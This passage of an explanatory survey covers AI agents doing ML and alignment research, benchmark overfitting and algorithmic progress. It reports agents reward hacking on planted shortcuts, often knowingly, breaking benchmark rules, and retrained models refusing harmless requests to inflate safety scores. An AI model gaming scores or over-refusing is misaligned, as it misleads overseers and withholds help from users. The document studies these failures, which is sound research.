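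The best program now runs in the app. Its error score on the withheld recordings was 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the program that people had built over several months. Most of the difference comes from one misjudged recording, which added 0.5 to the old program's error. Without that 0.5, the new program's error was still only about a third of the old one's. People had tuned the old program partly on about 20 of the same recordings, which gave it an advantage, but they had never optimized it for this score.

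### PostTrainBench

A language model that has only been pretrained can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. AI companies turn it into a useful assistant through further training, called post-training, which normally takes a team of specialists. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tests how well AI agents can do this job. In each run, an agent gets one of four small base models and one of seven benchmarks, and has ten hours on a GPU to raise the model's score on that benchmark. It can use the internet but gets no starter code or training data.

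The overall result is a weighted average. The weight of each benchmark is proportional to

1 / (score of the official post-trained models − score of the base models),

so benchmarks on which the companies' own post-training gained little count for more. The table gives this average and four of the seven benchmarks, in percent. Function calling means writing a correctly formatted request to another program.

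| Models | Weighted average | Function calling | GSM8K | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 12.8 | 8.5 |
| Base models shown a few examples | 18.1 | 1.7 | 45.0 | 31.5 | 22.6 |
| Base models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 41.0 | 24.7 | 25.5 |
| Official post-trained models | 51.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 71.5 | 36.2 |

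The best agent tripled the base models' average score but on average scored less than half as high as the official models. The tripling is less impressive than it sounds, because base models often fail by not answering in the required format, and showing them a few solved examples fixes much of this without any training. The agent's entire lead over untrained models given such examples comes from function calling. On the other six benchmarks, with the same weights, the agent's models average 18.9 and the untrained models with examples average 19.4.

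For function calling, agents sometimes post-trained models better than the companies that made them. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own post-trained version. Another small model reached 91%, compared with 84% for its official version. Rank and colleagues point out that the official models have to be good at conversation, reasoning and safety, among other things, while the agent needed to raise only one score.

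Results also varied greatly from run to run. GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% on function calling, with a standard deviation of 41 points. Scores were rising quickly with newer models, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9 on the whole benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, averaged 17.1.

Researchers have since built systems that raise scores on PostTrainBench itself. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several that do this, for example by organizing the search for training data or by dividing an agent's work into fixed stages.

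### How often agents cheat

PostTrainBench's rules forbid training on test questions, altering the scoring program and submitting a different model. Most agents acknowledged the rule about test questions early in their runs, but an audit still flagged most of them. Rank and colleagues used a language model to look for violations and gave any run with a detected violation the base model's score, so that cheating would not raise an agent's place on the leaderboard.

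*BAITBENCH* measures how often agents cheat when cheating is easy. In each of its three tasks, an agent builds a model that predicts from a table of data, and a planted shortcut raises the public score but fails on a hidden test. The study ran seven agents, using models from early 2026, and had two language models judge each run. On average, the judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking.

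Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cheating rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi's low rate is partly misleading, because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. It cheated in 46.8% of the remaining runs.

Telling agents not to use such shortcuts reduced the average rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the reduction. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of what they were doing in the large majority of their cheating runs, so ignorance wasn't the main problem. The task mattered more, with rates of 82.5% and 72.5% on the two tasks that also had a genuine pattern to find, and 16.3% on the third, where the labels were random and a model could do no better than chance without cheating.

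These tasks are designed to tempt agents to cheat, so the rates don't show how often the same agents cheat in ordinary work. The rate fell as the datasets grew, from 70.7% with 100 rows to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000, probably because more data makes real patterns easier to find. This trend didn't hold on the task with the highest rate, where the shortcut apparently remained the easiest way to get a high score.

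Even a low rate of cheating can be a problem when a loop keeps the highest score. Suppose 100 independent runs attempt the same task, and cheating always scores higher than honest work. If each run has a 1% chance of cheating, there is a 63% chance that at least one cheats and a cheating run wins. At 5%, the chance is more than 99%. The winning score therefore needs a check that the agents can't influence, such as a withheld test.

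### Tests of invention

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tests whether agents can invent methods as well as tune existing programs. It gives agents the code from five prominent 2025 research papers, with each paper's new method removed, and they must beat the older methods that remain. An agent running GPT-5 succeeded in one of 15 attempts, and in that attempt it also beat the paper's own method.

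The researchers divided the five tasks into 39 smaller ones, and the agent completed only 26.5% of these on average. It often managed its time poorly or persisted with weak hypotheses, and its results stopped improving after about nine hours. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between their best results and their usual ones. The study dates from February 2026, so newer models may do better.

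Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents no score to raise. They took the research questions of two unpublished conference papers and asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to write its own paper on each. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running costs and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

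The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed hypotheses much like the original authors'. But they tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. In both projects they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of the $3,000. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same faults.

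The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are a very small sample. Still, the AI reviewers that the agents consulted while working had raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds.

Some AI-written papers have done better in blind review. At a 2025 workshop, one of three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider such successes weak evidence, because conference reviews depend partly on luck and a developer can submit many papers and report only the accepted ones. They also call their own results early evidence, and plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

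### Why these results fit together

The tasks differ in how fully a score defines success. In autoresearch, a lower validation score is nearly the whole goal, and the agent learns within minutes whether an edit helped. Function calling is similar, since a request to another program is either correct or not. Agents can improve their scores on such tasks through many small changes, without needing to understand why each one works.

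A clear score is not always enough. Garikaparthi and colleagues also gave their agents a clear score, but a score only shows how good a method is after the agent has tried it. If no series of small improvements leads to the new method, the agent has to think of it first. Prime Intellect's agents had the same problem when they ran out of human records to build on.

In Kirgis and colleagues' task, no score could determine whether a paper answered its question. The agents received criticism but didn't have to act on it, whereas autoresearch has to undo an edit when an experiment fails. They mostly responded by adding caveats to the paper. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found a similar weakness in 800 research runs by eight combinations of models and supporting software. The agents often didn't check their conclusions against their evidence or reconsider an approach that wasn't working.

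Deciding what to measure is even harder to reduce to a score. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to build benchmarks for other agents and revise them over ten rounds. They rejected any version that failed an AI review of its quality, because an agent can easily make a benchmark hard by making it impossible. Without human direction, the agent produced a benchmark that was saturated from the start, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 98 out of 100.

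Opus 5 scored 65.9 on one benchmark and 84.4 on another when a person supplied source material and specified in detail what to measure and how. A one-sentence description of the goal helped less, and the scores were 83.1 and 90.7. The exact differences are uncertain because each benchmark had only ten tasks and the result without human direction comes from a single run.

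## Anthropic's automated researchers: optimizing one benchmark or several

AI agents that optimize a single score can find changes that raise that score but help with nothing else. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship program ran two studies of agents that do alignment research, which aims to make AI models behave as people intend. In the first study, the agents optimized one score on one dataset. In the second, they had to improve on several benchmarks at once, and the researchers also tested what happened when only one benchmark counted.

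### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI models that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model replaces the human supervisor. The weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to outperform the weak one.

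In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

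The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. For example, if the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 65% has recovered 0.25 of the gap.

The agents proposed methods, ran their own experiments, and shared findings and code. They had no access to the correct labels, but could send predictions to a server and get a score back. They reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

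The contest was unequal because the agents worked for 800 hours in total and could invent new methods. They could also submit as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made the test set a validation set. Some of the 0.97 may therefore come from adaptive overfitting, so results on other datasets are better evidence.

### Where the first gains carried over

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on two new tasks, judging whether solutions to math problems were correct and whether computer programs were correct. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the study, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on math and 0.47 on code. Even the lower figure was about twice what the human-tuned methods had achieved. The second method recovered 0.75 on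 math but made the results on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate on code.

The researchers also tried one method in Anthropic's production training, on Claude Sonnet 4. This method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly by prompting the strong model for its own judgment. It gained 0.5 points, within the noise. On the production data, the model's judgments were too weak to correct many labels, though Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of prompting for them was too simple. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but it scored only 0.78 on the chat task in the full study. The trial therefore shows little about how the 0.97 method would perform in production.

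Some of the agents' other successes came from regularities in the data. On the math task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On the code task, agents worked out which programs came from the same model and which models' programs were more often correct. Shortcuts like these raise the score without solving the problem of learning from a weak teacher.

Wen and colleagues had prepared out-of-distribution tests, which use a different kind of data from the training data. The math tests used problems from a US contest, and the code tests used harder problems. Methods that used the shortcuts passed these tests too, probably because the same regularities held there. For instance, the most common answer to a contest problem may also be the right one.

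Testing a chat method on math and code is a stricter check, because nobody can design a method around patterns in data they haven't seen. Wen and colleagues recommend such checks and suggest giving agents several datasets to optimize from the start. Agents in both 2026 studies sometimes broke the rules, and the researchers excluded the cases they detected.

### Ten failures, several benchmarks each

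In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on fixing ten known faults of language models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). They chose faults that already had benchmarks, so they could judge each fix by its score. Much alignment research is harder to check, and the August results don't address the problem this creates. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that such research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving people wrongly confident that a model is safe.

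Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a way to retrain a small model of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the model then trained for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents shared a forum and a leaderboard. They knew which benchmarks counted toward the score but never saw the questions, and they didn't know which benchmark the researchers had held out. They could not train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

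Each fault had three to five scored benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed:

g = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which for k benchmarks is the kth root of their product. The table compares two imaginary methods on three benchmarks.

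| Method | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 1% | 60% | 20% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An ordinary average would rank method A above B even though A does almost nothing for the third benchmark, while the geometric mean ranks B higher. If A brought no improvement on the third benchmark, or made performance there worse, its overall score would be zero. The geometric mean also helps an agent choose what to work on next. Raising A's result on the third benchmark from 1% to 8% would double its overall score to 40%, while raising its result on the first to 100% would add less than one percentage point.

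The agents made progress on all ten faults. The results below come from the first version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen and colleagues repeated the training on a second, larger model, and the last column shows how many times larger it was.

| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method | Size of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
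| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2× |
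| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secretive actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

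The method at the top of each leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten faults. The held-out test was easier for power seeking and privacy, where it was a separate part of a benchmark that the agents had optimized, such as a new set of text-based games. For the other eight, it was a different dataset or a different kind of task.

For further tests, Chen and colleagues picked whichever of the leading methods did best on the held-out benchmark. The gains on the held-out benchmarks remained when they applied these methods to the larger models. They also ran open-ended audits with Petri, in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behavior. A judge then rates the tested model's worst behavior from 1 (safe) to 10. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every fault and length of conversation. The audits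 are the most independent evidence in the main experiment because nobody had used their results to choose a method.

### Scoring only one benchmark

To find out whether the gains carried over because methods were scored on several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues scored one prompt injection team on only one, Open Prompt Injection. They then tested the team's best method on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Did it count toward the score? | Gap closed |
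|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Yes | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extracting secrets | No | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, taking control | No | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | No | 69.4% |

The team that was scored on the first three benchmarks together had a geometric mean of 79%. Since no method can close more than 100% of a gap, that team's best method must have closed at least 49% of the gap on each one. The difference is large, but it comes from a single run with one scored benchmark.

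Chen and colleagues conclude that the single-benchmark method had learned something specific to Open Prompt Injection, but their text mentions only the first three results. The 69.4% appears in a chart in the first version and shows that the method carried over very well to one unseen benchmark. This may be because Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent both hide instructions in material the model is processing, while Tensor Trust comes from an online game in which players attack a model directly. The method seems to have worked beyond one benchmark, but only against one type of attack.

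The researchers repeated the experiment on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents took part, and each team optimized a different benchmark. Together the agents proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453 of them, of which 405 passed the checks for side effects. The best method from a typical agent closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench or 79.2% on StrongREJECT, depending on which benchmark its team was optimizing.

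On average, almost none of this carried over to measures that the teams had not optimized. For each team's winner, Chen and colleagues averaged the change on three such measures, and the result was always within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. In each case, one measure rose and the other two fell. One of the three is the share of harmless requests that the model still answers, as Chen and colleagues explain in the web version. The average therefore combines resistance to jailbreaks with willingness to help, and a gain in one could cancel out a loss in the other. The winners brought no general improvement, but they may still have affected the results on the unseen jailbreak benchmarks.

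Refusing more requests was an easy way to raise a single jailbreak score. On HarmBench, methods that failed the check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests; the minimum was 58%.

### Leaderboard position and audit results

Methods higher on the leaderboard did not always produce safer models. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues ranked every method that had a positive score and passed the capability check. They then ran 100 audits on each of four methods from different parts of the ranking. A lower audit score indicates a safer model.

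| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving up to the middle of the leaderboard brought most of the improvement. On prompt injection, the middle method achieved 6.2 points, compared with the winner's 6.6. On deception, the winner was no safer than the middle method, and the difference was well within the margin of error. The bottom method on deception was less safe than the untrained model, even though it had improved on every scored benchmark.

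Chen and colleagues present this as an open question, because four methods for each of two faults are too few to tell whether progress in the audits stops above the middle or only slows down. The benchmarks may have been unable to bring any further improvement, or such small models may already have been about as safe as half an hour of training could make them. Each further point in the audit may also require a larger gain in the benchmark score. Audit scores for prompt injection had little room to rise, because the maximum is 1. Scores for deception had plenty of room, so the lack of improvement there is more informative.

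Luck may also contribute. A winner has the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so its lead over the middle of the group is probably somewhat exaggerated.

Two other runs suggest that scores near the top do not predict audit results well. In these runs, agents could train only methods that another AI model rated as surprising. For power seeking, the new winner closed 41% of the gap, the same as the usual winner, but was much safer in the audits. For sycophancy, the new winner closed 34%, compared with 23% for the usual approach after a similar number of attempts, but it did worse in the audits, where it was barely better than the untrained model.

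### When the audit becomes the score

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used the audit itself as the score. Twelve agents spent a week retraining a 32-billion-parameter model to behave better in ten respects, including deception, sycophancy and assisting self-harm. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0 and beat the best accepted one, which got 21.6, in nine of the ten respects. The researchers had to reject it because it refused too many harmless requests. Every submission that scored between those two failed for the same reason.

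Scoring methods on several safety measures therefore doesn't prevent every shortcut. It penalizes a method that improves only one measure, but refusing more requests improves nearly all of them at once. Only a check for unhelpfulness exposed the problem. A second run with a 72-billion-parameter model had the same problem.

But the agents did not have to make one kind of safety worse to improve another. In the run with the smaller model, 116 of the 340 scored submissions improved all ten measures, as did nine of the ten best accepted submissions.

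Chen and colleagues also tried this approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before it had received most of Anthropic's alignment training. An agent running the slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is more encouraging than the earlier production trial, but the agent had optimized the same audit score that the researchers used for the comparison. In the small-model experiments, the audits had been an independent check.

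### The check on general ability

Retraining a model to be safer can make it worse at other tasks. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues tested every retrained model on 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K problems and 200 tasks from IFEval, which measures how exactly a model follows instructions. They rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for its score on one of these tests was entirely below the model's interval before retraining.

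This check could miss large losses. If a model gets 70% of 200 questions right, the interval extends about 6 points in each direction. Two such intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are more than 12 points apart. Chen and colleagues estimate that drops of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass the check.

Some drops were nearly that large. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The method against reward hacking also lost 10 points on GSM8K. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why instruction-following fell for all ten methods. The agents had to pass the check but gained nothing from passing it by a wide margin, so they had little reason to avoid such losses.

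In the first version of the study, Chen and colleagues wrote that the agents' methods preserved general capability. They later changed the wording to "largely preserving". Comparing the two models' answers question by question would have detected smaller losses.

### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research to propose methods. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours of searching to overtake it. For jailbreaks, the best human idea that passed the capability check closed 10% of the gap and the agents' best closed 67%. For sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%.

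But the people could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents could learn from about 150 attempts. This was a serious handicap because an idea scored zero if one benchmark didn't improve, and the person who proposed it had no chance to notice and fix the problem. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people could choose the benchmarks and refine the methods that agents find.

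The human ideas didn't help the agents as starting points either. Thirty runs that began with a human idea did about as well as 30 that began without one. In the first study, though, giving each agent a different, vaguely worded direction had helped considerably. Agents without assigned directions soon settled on similar methods and recovered less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the human-tuned methods. The first study's comparison of agents with and without directions involved only one team of each kind. In the August study, the researchers compared seven teams that each received five different human ideas with seven that received none. The ideas made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

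The agents relied heavily on established approaches, so these experiments don't show that agents can do without human ideas. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. Every run in the main comparison also had access to a survey of published research that other agents had prepared.

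## How much of the progress came from competition on benchmarks

While researchers competed on benchmarks, they also used far more computing power and data, and many more people joined the field. A larger model often scores higher without any new idea, so rising scores alone don't show how much competition contributed. Nobody can rerun those years without benchmarks, but researchers have estimated how much of the improvement came from better methods, and others have re-tested published methods to see which ones worked.

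### Better methods or more computing

One way to measure progress in methods is to ask how much computing it takes to reach a fixed score. If better methods halve that amount every T months, a score that took C₀ units of computing at the start takes

C = C₀ / 2^(t/T)

units t months later. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated a halving time of nine months for ImageNet. At that rate, an accuracy that took 1,000 units of computing in 2012 would take 1,000 / 2⁴, or about 63, three years later. The estimate is rough. Its 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months, so the answer could be anywhere from 2 to 370 units.

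Erdil and Besiroglu fitted an equation that predicts a published model's accuracy from its computing, its number of training images and its date. When later models did better with the same computing and data, they attributed the difference to methods. A simpler approach is to track how much computing it takes to reach one chosen accuracy, but the result depends heavily on the choice. They calculated that the computing needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.7 months for 88%. The rates differ because old methods can often reach an easy target with more computing, while no realistic amount would get them to a hard one.

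How much credit better methods get also depends on whether one adds them before or after the extra computing, so the researchers averaged the credit over every possible order, which gives what are called Shapley values. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did the same for language models, using more than 200 published results on predicting text. The table includes the transformer, the network design behind BERT and GPT.

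| Test | Models compared | Better methods | Larger models or more computing | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 to ViT-e, a much larger model | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| Text prediction | A 2012 recurrent network to a 2018 transformer | 33% | 41% | 26% |
| Text prediction | The 2018 transformer to GPT-3 | 7% | 57% | 36% |

Across the comparisons, methods accounted for roughly 25 to 70% of the improvement on ImageNet and 5 to 40% on text. Their share fell over time, probably because spending on computing grew faster. Ho and colleagues found no clear sign that methods were improving more slowly, and the halving time they estimated for text, 8.4 months, is close to the one for ImageNet.

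"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that better methods improved models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, while the computing actually used grew about a million-fold. The 22,000 figure is very uncertain because it depends on how long it took for better methods to halve the computing needed for a given level of performance, and errors in that halving time compound over nine years. The 95% interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which gives gains from about 17 million-fold down to 190-fold. No models in the data directly show a gain as large as 22,000-fold. Methods and computing budgets also grew together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and "methods" here includes better training data.

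None of these percentages measures how much progress came from benchmark competition. Researchers would have found some of the methods without leaderboards. But companies probably paid for larger models partly because of benchmark results, much as researchers adopted pretraining because of GLUE, so competition may account for some of the progress that these studies attribute to computing.

### Two changes behind most of the gain

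Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual changes behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain. They replaced components of a small modern transformer with older versions and measured how much more computation it needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, a type of network that was common for text before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

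The transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with scale. At a lower target error, which takes more computing to reach, it was 29 times as efficient. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to transformers. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, under which developers increase training data in step with model size, also matters more at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it improved efficiency by a further factor of 3.7. Everything else they counted added a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Because these gains multiply, their shares must be measured on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the total.

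This is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. LSTMs might also have scaled better with more careful tuning. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate it was meant to explain.

Measured efficiency can rise without any new ideas. If a company trains the same kind of transformer with more computing each year, the transformer's lead over an LSTM keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one such series of models would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers. Some apparently steady progress in methods may therefore come from applying growing budgets to a few old discoveries.

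Benchmarks clearly helped the transformer spread. Its inventors tested it on WMT, a public translation benchmark, and Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that it matched a 2014 system on that benchmark with 61 times less computing. The Chinchilla rule came from experiments on how error falls as models and datasets grow, not from a leaderboard contest.

### Re-testing published improvements

The changes in that experiment had already become standard. Most published improvements never do, and several re-tests suggest that many didn't work as well as their papers reported.

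*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined metric learning methods, which train a network to place similar pictures close together for uses such as image search and face recognition. Papers had often reported more than twice the accuracy of ten-year-old methods, but some gave the new method a better starting network. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet-50 while its competitors used GoogLeNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet-50 gets 48.7% on a dataset of bird photographs and GoogLeNet gets 41.1%. Most papers also tuned their methods on the test set. When Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and tuned each one on held-back training data, most performed about equally, and the improvement over the years was marginal at best.

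Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found 26 relevant conference papers that proposed neural networks for recommender systems, and could rerun 12 of them (*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*). They kept each paper's datasets and scoring, and nearly always its published settings, but also tuned older methods, trying 50 combinations of settings for each. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar customers liked, beat 8 of the 12 networks. Including other older methods, among them the matrix factorization that the Netflix contest made popular, raised the number to 11. The remaining network was clearly better on only one dataset.

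The lack of a common benchmark contributed to this failure. The papers used different datasets and measures and compared against different older methods, so a new method could look good because the older ones it was compared with were weak. A shared leaderboard would have kept well-tuned older methods visible. But metric learning papers did share datasets, so a common test isn't enough when teams change several things at once.

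In the largest re-test, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in one program and trained the resulting models with nearly the same settings. Of the 51 variants, only 15 ended with a lower prediction error than the original, and several of those were slower or had many more parameters. But the best simple changes were real improvements. For example, SwiGLU, which alters a small calculation inside each layer, raised the SuperGLUE score from about 71 to 76 without slowing training.

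Fixed settings could have put some changes at a disadvantage, so the researchers tried 25 other configurations for one of them, the Universal Transformer. It still didn't match the original Transformer. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and all six who replied said it was correct.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) count only about five meaningful improvements in the earlier study. They repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes on models with 1.2 billion parameters, and six scored noticeably higher than the standard model on a set of 12 benchmarks. But even if all 19 were useless, there would be a 62% chance that at least one would pass an ordinary significance test. Only two changes passed a stricter test that allows for this, and one of those made training break down at 3 billion parameters.

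That standard probably rejects some small but real gains. Zhao and colleagues also successfully trained seven promising variants at the larger size, and all seven beat the standard model by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They trained the larger standard model only once, so an unlucky run could have made every variant look better. But at the smaller size, the score varied by only about 0.2 points between runs, too little to explain the difference if larger models vary similarly.

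### How a loop can waste most of its steps

Suppose researchers publish 100 changes, of which 95 do nothing and five each cut the computing needed for training by 20%. If everyone adopts those five and their gains multiply, training takes about a third as much computing as before. In practice the combined gain would be smaller, because improvements overlap. The other 95 took time and money, but later models don't have to include them.

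Adoption is a stricter filter than publication. Narang and colleagues noted that the most widely used transformers included few of the proposed changes. But the useful ones did accumulate. SwiGLU and RMS normalization (a simpler way to keep the numbers inside a network in range) both did well in the 2021 re-test, and in 2026 both were part of the standard model that newer changes had to beat. A rare large advance such as the transformer can also make up for many failures.

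Researchers don't always adopt the right methods. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues point to two simple graph-based recommendation methods that worked well but that other researchers seldom used, even for comparison. A change that helps only at large scale is also easy to miss, because researchers usually try new ideas on small models first. We know from the record that researchers kept some valuable changes, but not how many they missed.

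### One scale for many benchmarks

A method that raises a model's score on one benchmark may not raise its score on others. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing.

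The index uses item-response theory, which estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. Recht and colleagues used a similar idea to explain why a harder test can widen the gap between two classifiers. In a standard version, a model with ability A should score

1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where s is how steeply scores rise with ability. Suppose s is 1 and an old model gets 50% on an easy benchmark and 10% on a harder one. The harder benchmark is then 2.2 units above the old model's ability. If a new model gets 50% on the harder benchmark, its ability is 2.2 units above the old model's, even if nobody ever gave it the easy one. The new model's score on a third benchmark extends the scale further, so saturated tests still help to place older models.

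Epoch AI's scale of model ability uses arbitrary units, set by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that estimated ability rose in roughly a straight line over time, although the calculation did not use release dates or training compute.

The ranking doesn't depend much on which benchmarks go into the index. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the index with a measure built from a different set of benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. If each gain had been specific to one test, the two measures would not correlate so strongly.

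But a high correlation is fairly easy to get across several years of models, because newer models are better at most things and almost any two abilities that both improved will correlate. Even with a correlation of 0.95, predictions of one measure from the other are typically off by about 0.3 standard deviations. The best models improved by about 1.2 standard deviations a year, so that error equals roughly three months of progress. The index is more useful for tracking progress over years than for comparing close rivals such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were roughly tied on it but not on Epoch's own work.

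The correlation also doesn't show what the benchmarks have in common. They may all measure a broad ability, but the same pattern would appear if developers prepared their models for many kinds of test at once. Because the index gives each model a single number, it can't show whether that number combines several separate abilities.

### Problems with no answer to memorize

Better evidence comes from questions nobody could answer when the developers trained the model. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It is one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

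No training data contained these solutions, although published work on related problems surely helped. Reporting only the successes hides how often the models fail, but it doesn't inflate the result the way reporting the best of many noisy scores does, because a correct proof remains correct however many attempts failed. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, so these successes are weaker evidence about work where people disagree about what counts as good.

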